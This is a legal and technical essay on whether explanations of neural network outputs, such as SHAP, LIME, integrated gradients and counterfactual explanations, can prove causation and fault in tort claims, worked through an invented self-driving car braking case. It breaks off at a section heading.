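# Can explanations of neural network outputs satisfy legal tests of causation and fault?

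## What does a claimant have to prove when a neural network's output leads to harm?

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation for harm from whoever is legally responsible for it. The claimant nearly always has to prove causation, meaning that someone's conduct or a defect in someone's product caused the harm, and often has to prove fault as well. Both are harder to prove when the harm results from the output of a neural network, the kind of software behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), because the engineers who build a network frequently cannot say why it produced one output rather than another. Computer scientists have developed methods for explaining such outputs. Whether those explanations can supply the proof that courts require depends partly on the methods and partly on what the claimant has to prove.

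### Neural networks and explanations of their outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a score for the presence of a pedestrian. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions for solving a problem. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explain that the developer of a network instead gathers examples and runs a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit those examples. They add that such a system often performs poorly when real conditions differ even slightly from the training data. For example, computer vision can fail on familiar objects under new lighting or against a new background.

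Anyone with access to a neural network can read its weights, but these are a long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "brake for a person standing next to a vehicle". Each output depends on very many weights at once, so there is no faulty line for an expert to find, as they can hope to do when an ordinary program goes wrong. Lawyers call this difficulty opacity, or the "black box" problem. According to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, technical experts and developers cannot overcome it either.

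The metaphor can mislead because a system can be complex without being inexplicable in principle, as legal scholar Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*. Kim quotes a machine-learning researcher on a self-driving car that leaves the road: the car applied a "transparent and deterministic computation" to its input, using the weights produced by its training. Kim adds that current systems give the same output for the same input if all the relevant conditions are the same. This matters for proof because an expert with the right version of the network and the recorded input can run the event again. The full calculation is available for inspection, but nobody has an account of it short enough for a person to follow and check.

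Methods for explaining a neural network's output provide different kinds of information. Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Researchers can also alter the network's internal activity and observe what happens to the output. All of these methods examine how a finished network responds to an input. A bereaved family asking why a car did not brake may instead want to know why anyone put it on the road with a network that could not cope with that scene.

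### The elements of negligence

The most general claim in tort is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the defendant's position. It is also the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article. A claimant in negligence has to establish five elements:

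- duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care;
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- factual cause: the harm would not have happened without the breach, which is the but-for test;
- proximate cause: the harm was of a foreseeable kind and arose from the risk that made the conduct wrongful;
- damage: the claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

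Courts and textbooks divide up what a claimant must prove in different ways. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021), the two judges who gave the lead judgment set out six questions. Lord Burrows thought the six-step model unhelpful in that case and preferred seven more conventional questions. The substance is much the same, and American law has the same core. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the but-for test as the ordinary meaning of actual causation in American law.

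Under the but-for test, the court considers whether the harm would still have occurred if the defendant had acted carefully and everything else had stayed the same. A carelessly developed network is therefore compared with a carefully developed one, not with the absence of a network. The test also concerns a single event. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, distinguishes forward-looking causation, the probability that a type of act will lead to a type of harm, from backward-looking causation, whether a particular act did lead to a particular harm, and places the but-for test in the second category. Evidence that networks with little night-time training miss more pedestrians would be forward-looking. It would help a claimant, but the claimant would still have to show that the lack of training made the difference on the night in question.

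Proximate cause, which English lawyers treat under the headings of legal causation and remoteness, limits liability for harm that passes the but-for test. In *Khan v Meadows*, a doctor negligently led a patient to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Had the patient known the truth, she would have had her pregnancy tested and ended it. Her son was born with haemophilia and, unrelatedly, autism. He would not have been born but for the doctor's mistake, so the mistake was a factual cause of the costs of both conditions. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable only for the haemophilia costs, because the consultation was about the risk of haemophilia. English judges analyse this limit as the scope of the defendant's duty. Nobody disputed what would have happened without the mistake, so more evidence on that point would not have helped the claimant. Wagner therefore treats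 proximate cause as a normative matter and leaves it out of an essay on what computers could contribute to proof of causation.

A defendant may also argue that a later, unconnected event broke the chain of causation between the breach and the harm. The Law Commission expects defendants in AI cases to argue that an unpredicted output was such an event, or that no one could reasonably have foreseen it.

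### The standard of proof

In civil cases the claimant has to prove these matters on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that each is more likely than not. A claimant who establishes a 60% probability that the breach caused the harm recovers in full, while one who establishes 40% recovers nothing. Kim contrasts this with proportional liability, under which the defendant in the second example would pay 40% of the loss. To be useful in court, an explanation of a network's output therefore has to move the probability of a legally relevant fact past one half, but it does not have to be certain. An explanation can be very accurate about the network without bearing on any such fact.

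English courts have relaxed the test in some cases. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and a senior judge chairs, published a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but it indicates how lawyers expect the existing rules to apply. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), highlights two kinds of uncertainty that the statement covers. The first arises when evidence is missing because the defendant failed to keep a record it should have kept. A court may then judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The second arises when science cannot supply the answer,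 as in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, an asbestos case in which the court accepted proof that the breach had materially increased the risk of injury. According to the statement, the opacity of AI "might" lead a court to approach causation differently, but the wording is cautious, and a claimant would be unwise to rely on it while ordinary proof is available.

### Product claims and strict liability

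A claimant can sometimes sue over a defective product instead. The claimant must then prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless. Under the European rules, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe them, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Many US states judge a design defect, a flaw in the product's plan, by whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

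Ramakrishnan reports that no state court in the United States has clearly resolved whether software on its own is a product. In the United Kingdom, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act does not extend to pure software, as a speaker on the taskforce's statement told the Law Gazette. This is a difficulty for a claim over a stand-alone program that reads medical scans, but largely not for a claim over a network inside a car, because a car is plainly a product.

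Product liability of this type is a form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but the claimant still has to prove causation. Under the broader strict regimes for dangerous activities, the claimant must prove that the damage came from the particular risk for which the defendant is responsible. Wagner argues that causation matters more under strict liability than under negligence because, without a breach of duty, the link between the risk and the damage becomes the main justification for making this defendant pay. Legislators can lighten the burden in other ways, for example with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court takes a fact as proved once stated conditions are met, unless the other side disproves it. The European Union has spent years debating such presumptions for AI.

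### The four links

Between a person's conduct and a harm that involves a neural network there are four links:

1. from conduct to model: somebody's choices about data, training, testing or release gave the network the form it had;
2. from model and input to output: the network, given a particular input, produced a particular output;
3. from output to action: a machine or a person acted, or failed to act, on the output;
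4. from action to harm: the action or inaction injured the claimant.

Many people may be involved at the start of this chain. The developer builds and trains the network, and the deployer puts it to use, but either role can be split among several firms. The Law Commission lists data collection, model training, design of the surrounding software, further training for a special task, testing, release and later monitoring, and notes that a different company may be responsible for each. Conduct later in the chain can also contribute. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program has no part in training it but decides how far its doctors rely on the results, which falls under link 3.

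A claimant in negligence has to prove each link between the breach and the harm. In a product claim the chain begins at the defect, so the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless in creating it, but still has to prove that it led to the harm. Courts in both kinds of claim examine a person's conduct or a product's defect, whereas most explanation methods address only link 2. They take the network as given and relate its output to its input or to activity inside it. A complete and correct account of link 2 can therefore leave the other three links unproved.

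### The braking case

An invented example makes the mismatch concrete. A car is travelling at 50 km/h at night. A pedestrian is in the road 25 m ahead, beside a parked van. The car's network processes the camera image and gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.42. The car brakes only at a score of 0.50 or above, so it does not brake, and it hits the pedestrian. The developer had used few night images in training and had also chosen the threshold of 0.50. Tests on the same network show what the score would have been in other conditions:

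| Scene | Score for "pedestrian" | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no van | 0.90 | Yes |
| Night, no van | 0.68 | Yes |
| Day, van | 0.64 | Yes |
| Night, van | 0.42 | No |

Darkness alone lowers the score by 0.22 and the van alone lowers it by 0.26. Neither is enough to stop the car from braking. Together they lower it by 0.48, which takes it below the threshold. (The threshold of 0.50 has no connection with the balance of probabilities. One is a setting in a car and the other is a rule about evidence, and a score of 0.42 is not a 42% chance of anything that a court has to decide.)

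Link 4 is fairly easy to prove here. At 50 km/h the car covers 25 m in 1.8 seconds. If it brakes hard on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 12 m, which leaves the system about 0.9 seconds to respond. Prompt braking would therefore have prevented the collision. If the pedestrian had stepped out 8 m ahead, the car could not have stopped in time, and the claimant would have to argue that a slower impact would have done less damage. Link 3 is also simple, because the car follows a fixed rule that it does not brake below 0.50.

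The table explains link 2 well by the standards of the field. It identifies which features of the scene lowered the score and by how much. But the darkness was not a breach of duty by anyone, and the developer did not park the van. The claimant's case against the developer rests on the shortage of night images in the training data, which belongs to link 1, and on the developer's choice of threshold, which took effect at link 3. The table does not include a network trained on more night images, and no row could show whether a reasonable developer would have collected them.

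Kim's argument that AI mediates harm and does not cause it by itself is a reason to keep those choices in view. When a brick falls on a passer-by, the causes include gravity, a flaw in the building, the passer-by's route and perhaps a person who meant to drop it, and a court looks beyond gravity. A network's output similarly results from human decisions interacting with surrounding conditions. Kim claims that human control over the output has been dispersed among many people but not lost. Saying that "the AI caused the crash" ends the enquiry at link 2. Kim warns that courts may fail to assign liability in individual cases even though human conduct led to the output.

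On both sides of the Atlantic, the law mostly treats harm from an AI system as a question of a person's liability. AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued, so the Law Commission concludes that the enquiry into causation has to focus on a person who may be liable for the system. Mandagere explains that an owner cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee, because vicarious liability requires another person who committed a tort. Ramakrishnan cites a California statute that prohibits defendants from raising the autonomy of an AI system as a defence.

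Even if Kim is right about what a court should look for, the claimant may not be able to find it. Kim accepts that identifying the decisive act or omission is the real challenge, but is fairly hopeful about cases in which a model gradually loses accuracy, because a limited set of factors is likely to explain the decline, provided that developers keep proper records and claimants can obtain them. The braking case is less favourable because its network had the weakness from the start. Fernández Llorca and colleagues are more pessimistic in general. Even if the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs, they expect an expert to face serious technical difficulty in proving fault or defect, so they favour easing the burden of proof. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee goes further and argues that opacity threatens the legal tests themselves. Kim still seems right about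 what to look for, and the pessimists do not really disagree. The difficulty they describe is in tracing an output back to a person's choice or a product's flaw, which would be unnecessary if the inquiry stopped at the network.

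## Does a feature's attribution score show that it caused the output?

Feature attribution is one of the most common ways to explain a network's output, and an expert in the braking case would probably start with it. Measured from a daytime scene with no van, darkness scores −0.22 and the van −0.26, which together lower the network's output from 0.90 to 0.42. Darkness and the van did each cause the car not to brake, but the scores alone don't show this, because another network could have exactly the same scores without both being causes.

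### How the methods calculate a score

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which builds a simple approximation of the network that holds only near one input. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy, gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original, and fits a simple sum to the results, with one coefficient for each patch as its score. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches cannot explain a network that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Darkness also belongs to the whole picture, so an expert who wants a score for it has to define it as a feature and produce a daytime version of the scene.

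SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the features are the players. The proceeds are the difference between the actual output and a baseline, which is the output for a reference input or an average over many inputs. The calculation adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes when its turn comes:

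$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, darkness and the van, there are only two orders. Darkness lowers the score by 0.22 whether it comes first (0.90 to 0.68) or after the van (0.64 to 0.42), so its Shapley value is −0.22. The van's Shapley value, calculated the same way, is −0.26.

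Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has all three of a set of desirable properties, two of which are that the scores add up exactly to the output and that a feature's score never falls when a change to the network increases that feature's contribution. Calculating exact scores takes a lot of computation, since twenty features form more than a million groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Software therefore usually estimates the values from samples.

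Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is cheaper but needs access to the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

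These scores also add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness.

### Two networks with the same scores

Network A is the network in the braking case. Network B produces the same outputs as network A for the accident scene and a clear daytime scene, but it performs much worse when a scene has a single difficulty.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
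| Day, no van | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Night, no van | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Day, van | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Night, van (the accident) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value of darkness | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Shapley value of the van | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Does the car brake without the darkness? | Yes | No |
| Does the car brake without the van? | Yes | No |

In network B, darkness lowers the score by 0.42 if it is added first but by only 0.02 if the van is already there, which averages 0.22. The van lowers the score by 0.46 if it is added first and by 0.06 if darkness is already there, which averages 0.26. These averages are the Shapley values, and an expert who reported only them would give the court the same two numbers for both networks.

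Yet the but-for test gives opposite answers about these features for the two networks. With network A, the car brakes if either the darkness or the van is removed. Network B's score rises only to 0.44 without the darkness and 0.48 without the van, so the car still hits the pedestrian in both cases. The darkness alone was enough to stop network B from braking, and so was the van. Both the law and formal theories of causation need to treat this pattern specially.

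The difference could decide a lawsuit. Suppose that more night images in training would have fixed the network's weakness in the dark and changed nothing else. Network A would have scored 0.64 in the accident scene and the car would have braked, so the shortage of night images passes the but-for test. Network B would have scored 0.44, too low for the car to brake, so the developer could argue that its carelessness made no difference. The Shapley value doesn't show this difference because it is an average of darkness's effect in the actual scene, where the van was present, and its effect in a scene that never occurred.

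The other methods do little better. Suppose network B's score varies smoothly between the four scenes as 0.90 − 0.42*d* − 0.46*v* + 0.40*dv*, where *d* and *v* run from 0 (no darkness, no van) to 1. Integrated gradients then gives attributions of −0.22 and −0.26 again, as does LIME if it weights all four scenes equally. If LIME instead halves a scene's weight for each feature that differs from the accident scene, network B's attributions shrink to about −0.15 and −0.19, which distinguishes it from the other network. But LIME's approximation still gives the daytime scene with the van a score of 0.53, above the braking threshold, when network B's real score is 0.44.

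A score of zero can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes all of the output to the input of 1 and none to the input of 3, while Shapley values split it equally. The paper describes a preference between these results as somewhat subjective. But setting the input of 3 to zero would reduce the output to zero, so that input passes the but-for test despite its score of zero.

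### The choice of baseline

All the scores for the braking case depend on using a clear daytime scene as the baseline. An expert could just as well use an ordinary night with no van. Darkness would then be part of the baseline and score zero, and the van would be assigned the whole drop from 0.68 to 0.42 in network A. Both calculations are correct, but a developer would prefer the one in which darkness scores zero.

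SHAP often uses an average over a sample of data as its baseline, so the choice of sample determines the baseline. For the same crash in network A, darkness gets a score of −0.21 when 5% of the scenes in the sample are at night and −0.11 when 50% are.

For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, because the network's prediction for it is neutral. Their formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline value, so a black pixel in the camera image scores zero however the network uses it. At night, a pedestrian in black clothes could therefore be almost absent from the explanation of why the network missed them.

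No choice of baseline can supply the comparison that the but-for test requires, which is with a carefully trained network in the same scene.

### Features that depend on one another

Darkness and parked vans may not be independent, since tradespeople tend to park their vans at home overnight. This complicates the calculation of $v(S)$, which requires filling in values for the features outside $S$. Those values can be the ones that usually accompany the known features, or they can be chosen without regard to the known features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the first way but treated the features as independent to simplify the calculation.

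Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the shortcut was right and the definition wrong. In their example, a model copies feature X1 and ignores feature X2, but the two always have the same value in the data, 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 1, the original definition still gives X2 a score of 0.25 because its value reveals X1's. If the method instead sets X2 by intervention and leaves X1 alone, X2 scores zero. In the van example, the original definition could therefore give darkness a nonzero score even if the network ignored it.

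Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) objected in *Causal Shapley Values* that the shortcut leaves out causes that act outside the model. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The season still affects the prediction, because it affects the temperature. A causal Shapley value credits the season for this indirect effect, while the shortcut gives the season a score of zero. I think the shortcut's defenders are mostly asking whether the model used an input, while Heskes and colleagues are mostly asking whether a fact in the world led to the output.

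A court may care about both, but the second requires a causal model of the world outside the car, and the other side can dispute that model.

Recent work has made the choice of Shapley version more explicit but has not settled it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values name the version it uses, since the versions agree only when the features are independent. *Null importance* (2026) shows that the meaning of a zero score also depends on the version. Proposed fixes include *Causal SHAP* (2025), which adjusts each score by the feature's estimated causal effect, and *cc-Shapley* (2026), which builds causal knowledge into the calculation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) identifies flaws in earlier variants, including causal ones, and proposes another.

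Such repairs also have limits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and finds that the interventional version of SHAP does not help when the features have equal causal effects. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) had already shown that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with correlated inputs, and proposed scoring groups of features instead. A group score of −0.48 for darkness and the van would be accurate for both network A and network B, since removing both features restores 0.90. But a court could not tell from that score whether removing one feature was enough.

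### Tests against real models

Networks A and B are invented, so they show only that scores and but-for answers can conflict. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how often this happens in trained models. They treated a feature as necessary, in the sense of a but-for cause, if changing it alone would change the model's output, and as sufficient if keeping it fixed would preserve the output whatever happened to the other features. For 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income and credit, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and searched for changes that would reverse the output.

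In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three features reversed the output in less than half of the attempts, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed it almost every time. The top features were not sufficient either, because in German-Credit and Adult-Income the search could nearly always reverse the output while leaving any one of them fixed. LendingClub was a partial exception because one feature, a loan grade that already summarises the borrower's credit record, dominated the model. When the search needed to find only one reversal, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough.

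The comparison puts the top features at a disadvantage because seventeen features offer far more ways to reverse an output than one does. Some of the tests also required eight different reversals, which a feature with few possible values may be unable to produce. Features with higher scores were generally more necessary than those with lower scores, but this pattern was weaker in a neural network that used 222 features to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. The scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation there, and changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed the output about twice as often as changing either of its top two.

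Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.) Suppose an expert wants to infer from a feature's score whether the output rises or falls when that feature increases slightly. For any class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem states

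$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for models of each kind. A rule that is sure to recognise 80% of the rising cases can guarantee no more than 20% of the falling ones, which is what random guessing achieves.

For any behaviour near the actual input and any score, the proof constructs a network that has both. This is possible because the score also depends on how the network behaves far from the actual input, towards the baseline, and that behaviour can change without affecting the network near the input. Networks A and B come from a similar but simpler construction.

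A guarantee over all possible networks is a demanding standard, and the theorem does not show that the score is misleading for the particular network in a car. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so their results are weaker evidence about a whole van or pedestrian.

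The proposed remedy is to run the network repeatedly with the feature changed. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which the pixels matter, with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change too abruptly. An expert with access to the network could easily do that many runs.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) suggests that the problem also persists inside networks. It compared SHAP scores for units of a network's internal activity with the units' measured effects. Most of the apparent links between the two disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. SHAP was fairly good at finding a signal that the researchers had inserted, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its scores for deleted signals were close to chance, at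 0.52 and 0.51. The signals concerned sentiment, not pedestrians, but the weakness with absent signals is discouraging for a case about something that a network failed to detect.

### When the methods disagree

Even without deliberate manipulation, two experts can apply standard methods to the same output and get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom often encountered such disagreements. They also compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words.

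For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, also conclude in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that no method is clearly better than the others.

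*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the explanations agree. That might prevent a dispute between experts in court, but agreement is weak evidence of causation. Shapley values and integrated gradients agree perfectly about network B, and both would lead a reader to expect the car to brake if the van were absent.

Judges and jurors might also struggle to use the coloured maps that attribution methods often produce for images. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. On everyday images, people shown either of two kinds of attribution map were right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 72% for people shown only the network's confidence and 76% for people shown three similar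 training images. On pictures of dog breeds, neither kind of map helped. Finding the cause of a wrong label is a different task, but a court would be unwise to assume that a map makes the cause obvious.

### Attribution as a way to find candidates

Attributions can still help an investigator. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as a possible factor and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted it. The explanations drew attention to a feature that many of the students had missed, and that feature pointed to a flaw in the training data. Tests on 60 further photographs confirmed that the classifier relied on snow or a light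 background.

If someone has already thought of a factor, an attribution score adds little, because an expert can remove that factor and run the network again. Testing 20 factors one at a time takes only 20 altered scenes. Scores are more valuable for factors that nobody has suggested, and for combinations. In network B, removing darkness alone changes the output by 0.02 and removing the van alone changes it by 0.06, so an expert who tested only single factors might dismiss both. Their large Shapley values are a good reason to remove them together, which raises the output to 0.90. The expert can report all three results to the court to answer the but-for question about each feature, which the Shapley values could not answer.

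## Does a counterfactual explanation answer the but-for question?

One counterfactual explanation in the braking case is that in daylight the network would have given "pedestrian" a score of 0.64 and the car would have braked. This identifies the darkness as a but-for cause of the failure to brake, but it doesn't show whether the conduct of the developer, whom the claimant is suing, was also one.

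### How a program finds the nearest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people who want to understand, challenge or change an automated decision. In their example, a loan applicant is told that the lender refused because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to know how the network works internally.

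A program finds the explanation by searching for an altered input $x'$ that gives a chosen output $y'$ and is as close as possible to the actual input $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f$ is the network and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs. The first term is large when the output misses its target, and the second is large when the altered input is far from the actual one. The program keeps raising $\lambda$, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to the target.

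To compare changes in features with different units, such as income and age, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Counterfactuals found with this formula also tend to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

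Suppose an expert in the braking case treats darkness and the van as features that are either present or absent. Removing either one is enough to make the car brake. In network B, the invented network with the same Shapley values, the nearest counterfactual removes both. Counterfactual explanations can therefore distinguish two networks with identical attribution scores.

### How closely this resembles the but-for test

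The but-for test holds everything constant except the defendant's conduct. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, explains that the court imagines correcting the conduct only enough to make it non-negligent.

Wachter and colleagues similarly define a counterfactual explanation as one that holds all other variables constant. Mothilal and Tan borrowed the idea of a but-for cause for their tests of LIME and SHAP. They point out that the features changed in a nearest counterfactual are but-for causes of the model's output.

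But a court imagines that the defendant had acted carefully, while the program changes the network's input. This mismatch is serious in a claim against a developer, because the search for a counterfactual keeps the network's weights fixed. If the developer carelessly used too few night images in training, the weights reflect that carelessness in every scene the program tries. "In daylight the car would have braked" describes the same poorly trained network in easier conditions. To compare it with a carefully trained network, an expert would have to change the network itself.

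The two methods also differ in how they select the change. In a lawsuit the claimant names the conduct, and the court examines it even if a smaller change elsewhere would have prevented the injury. Suppose a motorist drives at 60 km/h where the limit is 50 and hits a pedestrian who steps out 22 m ahead. The court imagines the motorist driving at 50. With one second to react and hard braking, the car would have needed about 26 m to stop, so it would still have hit the pedestrian, and the speeding fails the but-for test. A program that searched over speeds would find that the car would have stopped in time at 44 km/h, but if 50 was a safe speed, the motorist had no duty to drive at 44.

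In the but-for test, a court imagines the defendant's conduct changed only enough to make it lawful, then asks whether the injury would still have happened. A program that searches for counterfactual explanations keeps changing the input until the output changes. It will therefore nearly always find something that would have made a difference, and it can't produce the finding a defendant most wants, that the harm would have happened anyway.

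An investigator can avoid this problem by choosing the change. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool for questioning a driving program after a crash. In their simulated example, a self-driving car detects that another car is signalling a right turn. It enters the junction without the right of way, and the cars collide because the other one goes straight on. The investigator can test two changes:

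- Could a different signal have led the self-driving car to wait?
- Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling?

A reasonable driving program would give the answers yes and no, a reckless one no and no, and one designed to provoke crashes no and yes. The tool translates the program into logic, so it can prove what the car would do across a range of scenes, such as every position of the other car between two points. Such a proof takes much more computation than running a few examples, and Judson and colleagues tested the tool only in the laboratory. The answers still describe the car's behaviour and not the developer's conduct, although consistently reckless behaviour would be some evidence of what the developer had released.

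### Several nearest changes, and some impossible ones

If the program chooses the change, its choice depends on the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, undergraduate average and entrance exam score. One white student had a predicted grade above the average. The researchers looked for the nearest change that would bring the prediction down to the average, and three measures of distance gave three answers:

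| | Undergraduate average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

An undergraduate average of −1.6 is impossible. Before the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, 0 for white and 1 for black, the program had also proposed a race of 0.9 for this student.

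The counterfactuals for black students included a change of race to white, which was evidence that the network depended on race. The restricted search did not change race for white students, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. A developer therefore could not rule out the darkness as a cause by producing a counterfactual that mentions only the van.

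Images are even harder to explain this way, because a search over individual pixels often finds a scatter of changes too faint for a person to see, which computer scientists call an adversarial perturbation. Even if the car would have braked had some pixels been very slightly different, a court could not use that information. Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them as explanations. Instead of searching over pixels, an expert can create a realistic daytime version of the whole scene, but the opposing expert can then dispute its realism.

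Even when every option is possible, the nearest one can depend on the scaling. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders with different training data. A year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income when scaled by one lender's data and $10,000 when scaled by the other's. The lenders might therefore give the same applicant different explanations.

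The same thing can happen in the braking case if darkness and the van vary by degrees. Suppose the network's score is 0.90 − 0.22*d* − 0.26*v*, where *d* runs from 0 (daylight) to 1 (the actual darkness) and *v* from 0 (no van) to 1 (the van where it stood). Raising the score to 0.50 takes a 36% reduction in *d* or a 31% reduction in *v*. If both are measured on the same scale, moving the van is the nearest change. If each is instead scaled by how much it varies in the developer's data, and *d* varies 1.5 times as much as *v*, reducing the darkness is the nearest change.

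Barocas and colleagues argue that these choices give whoever provides the explanation power they can use in their own interest. In court, a developer's expert could truthfully report that the car would have braked if the van had not been there, without mentioning the darkness. This would direct attention to the person who parked the van.

They also identify assumptions about the model itself. One is that it stays the same over time. If the developer has updated the car's network since the accident, a counterfactual from the new version describes a different network. Another is that increasing a feature always moves the output in the same direction. If more light does not always raise the score, the result for full daylight does not settle what would have happened under a street lamp.

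### Changes that have consequences

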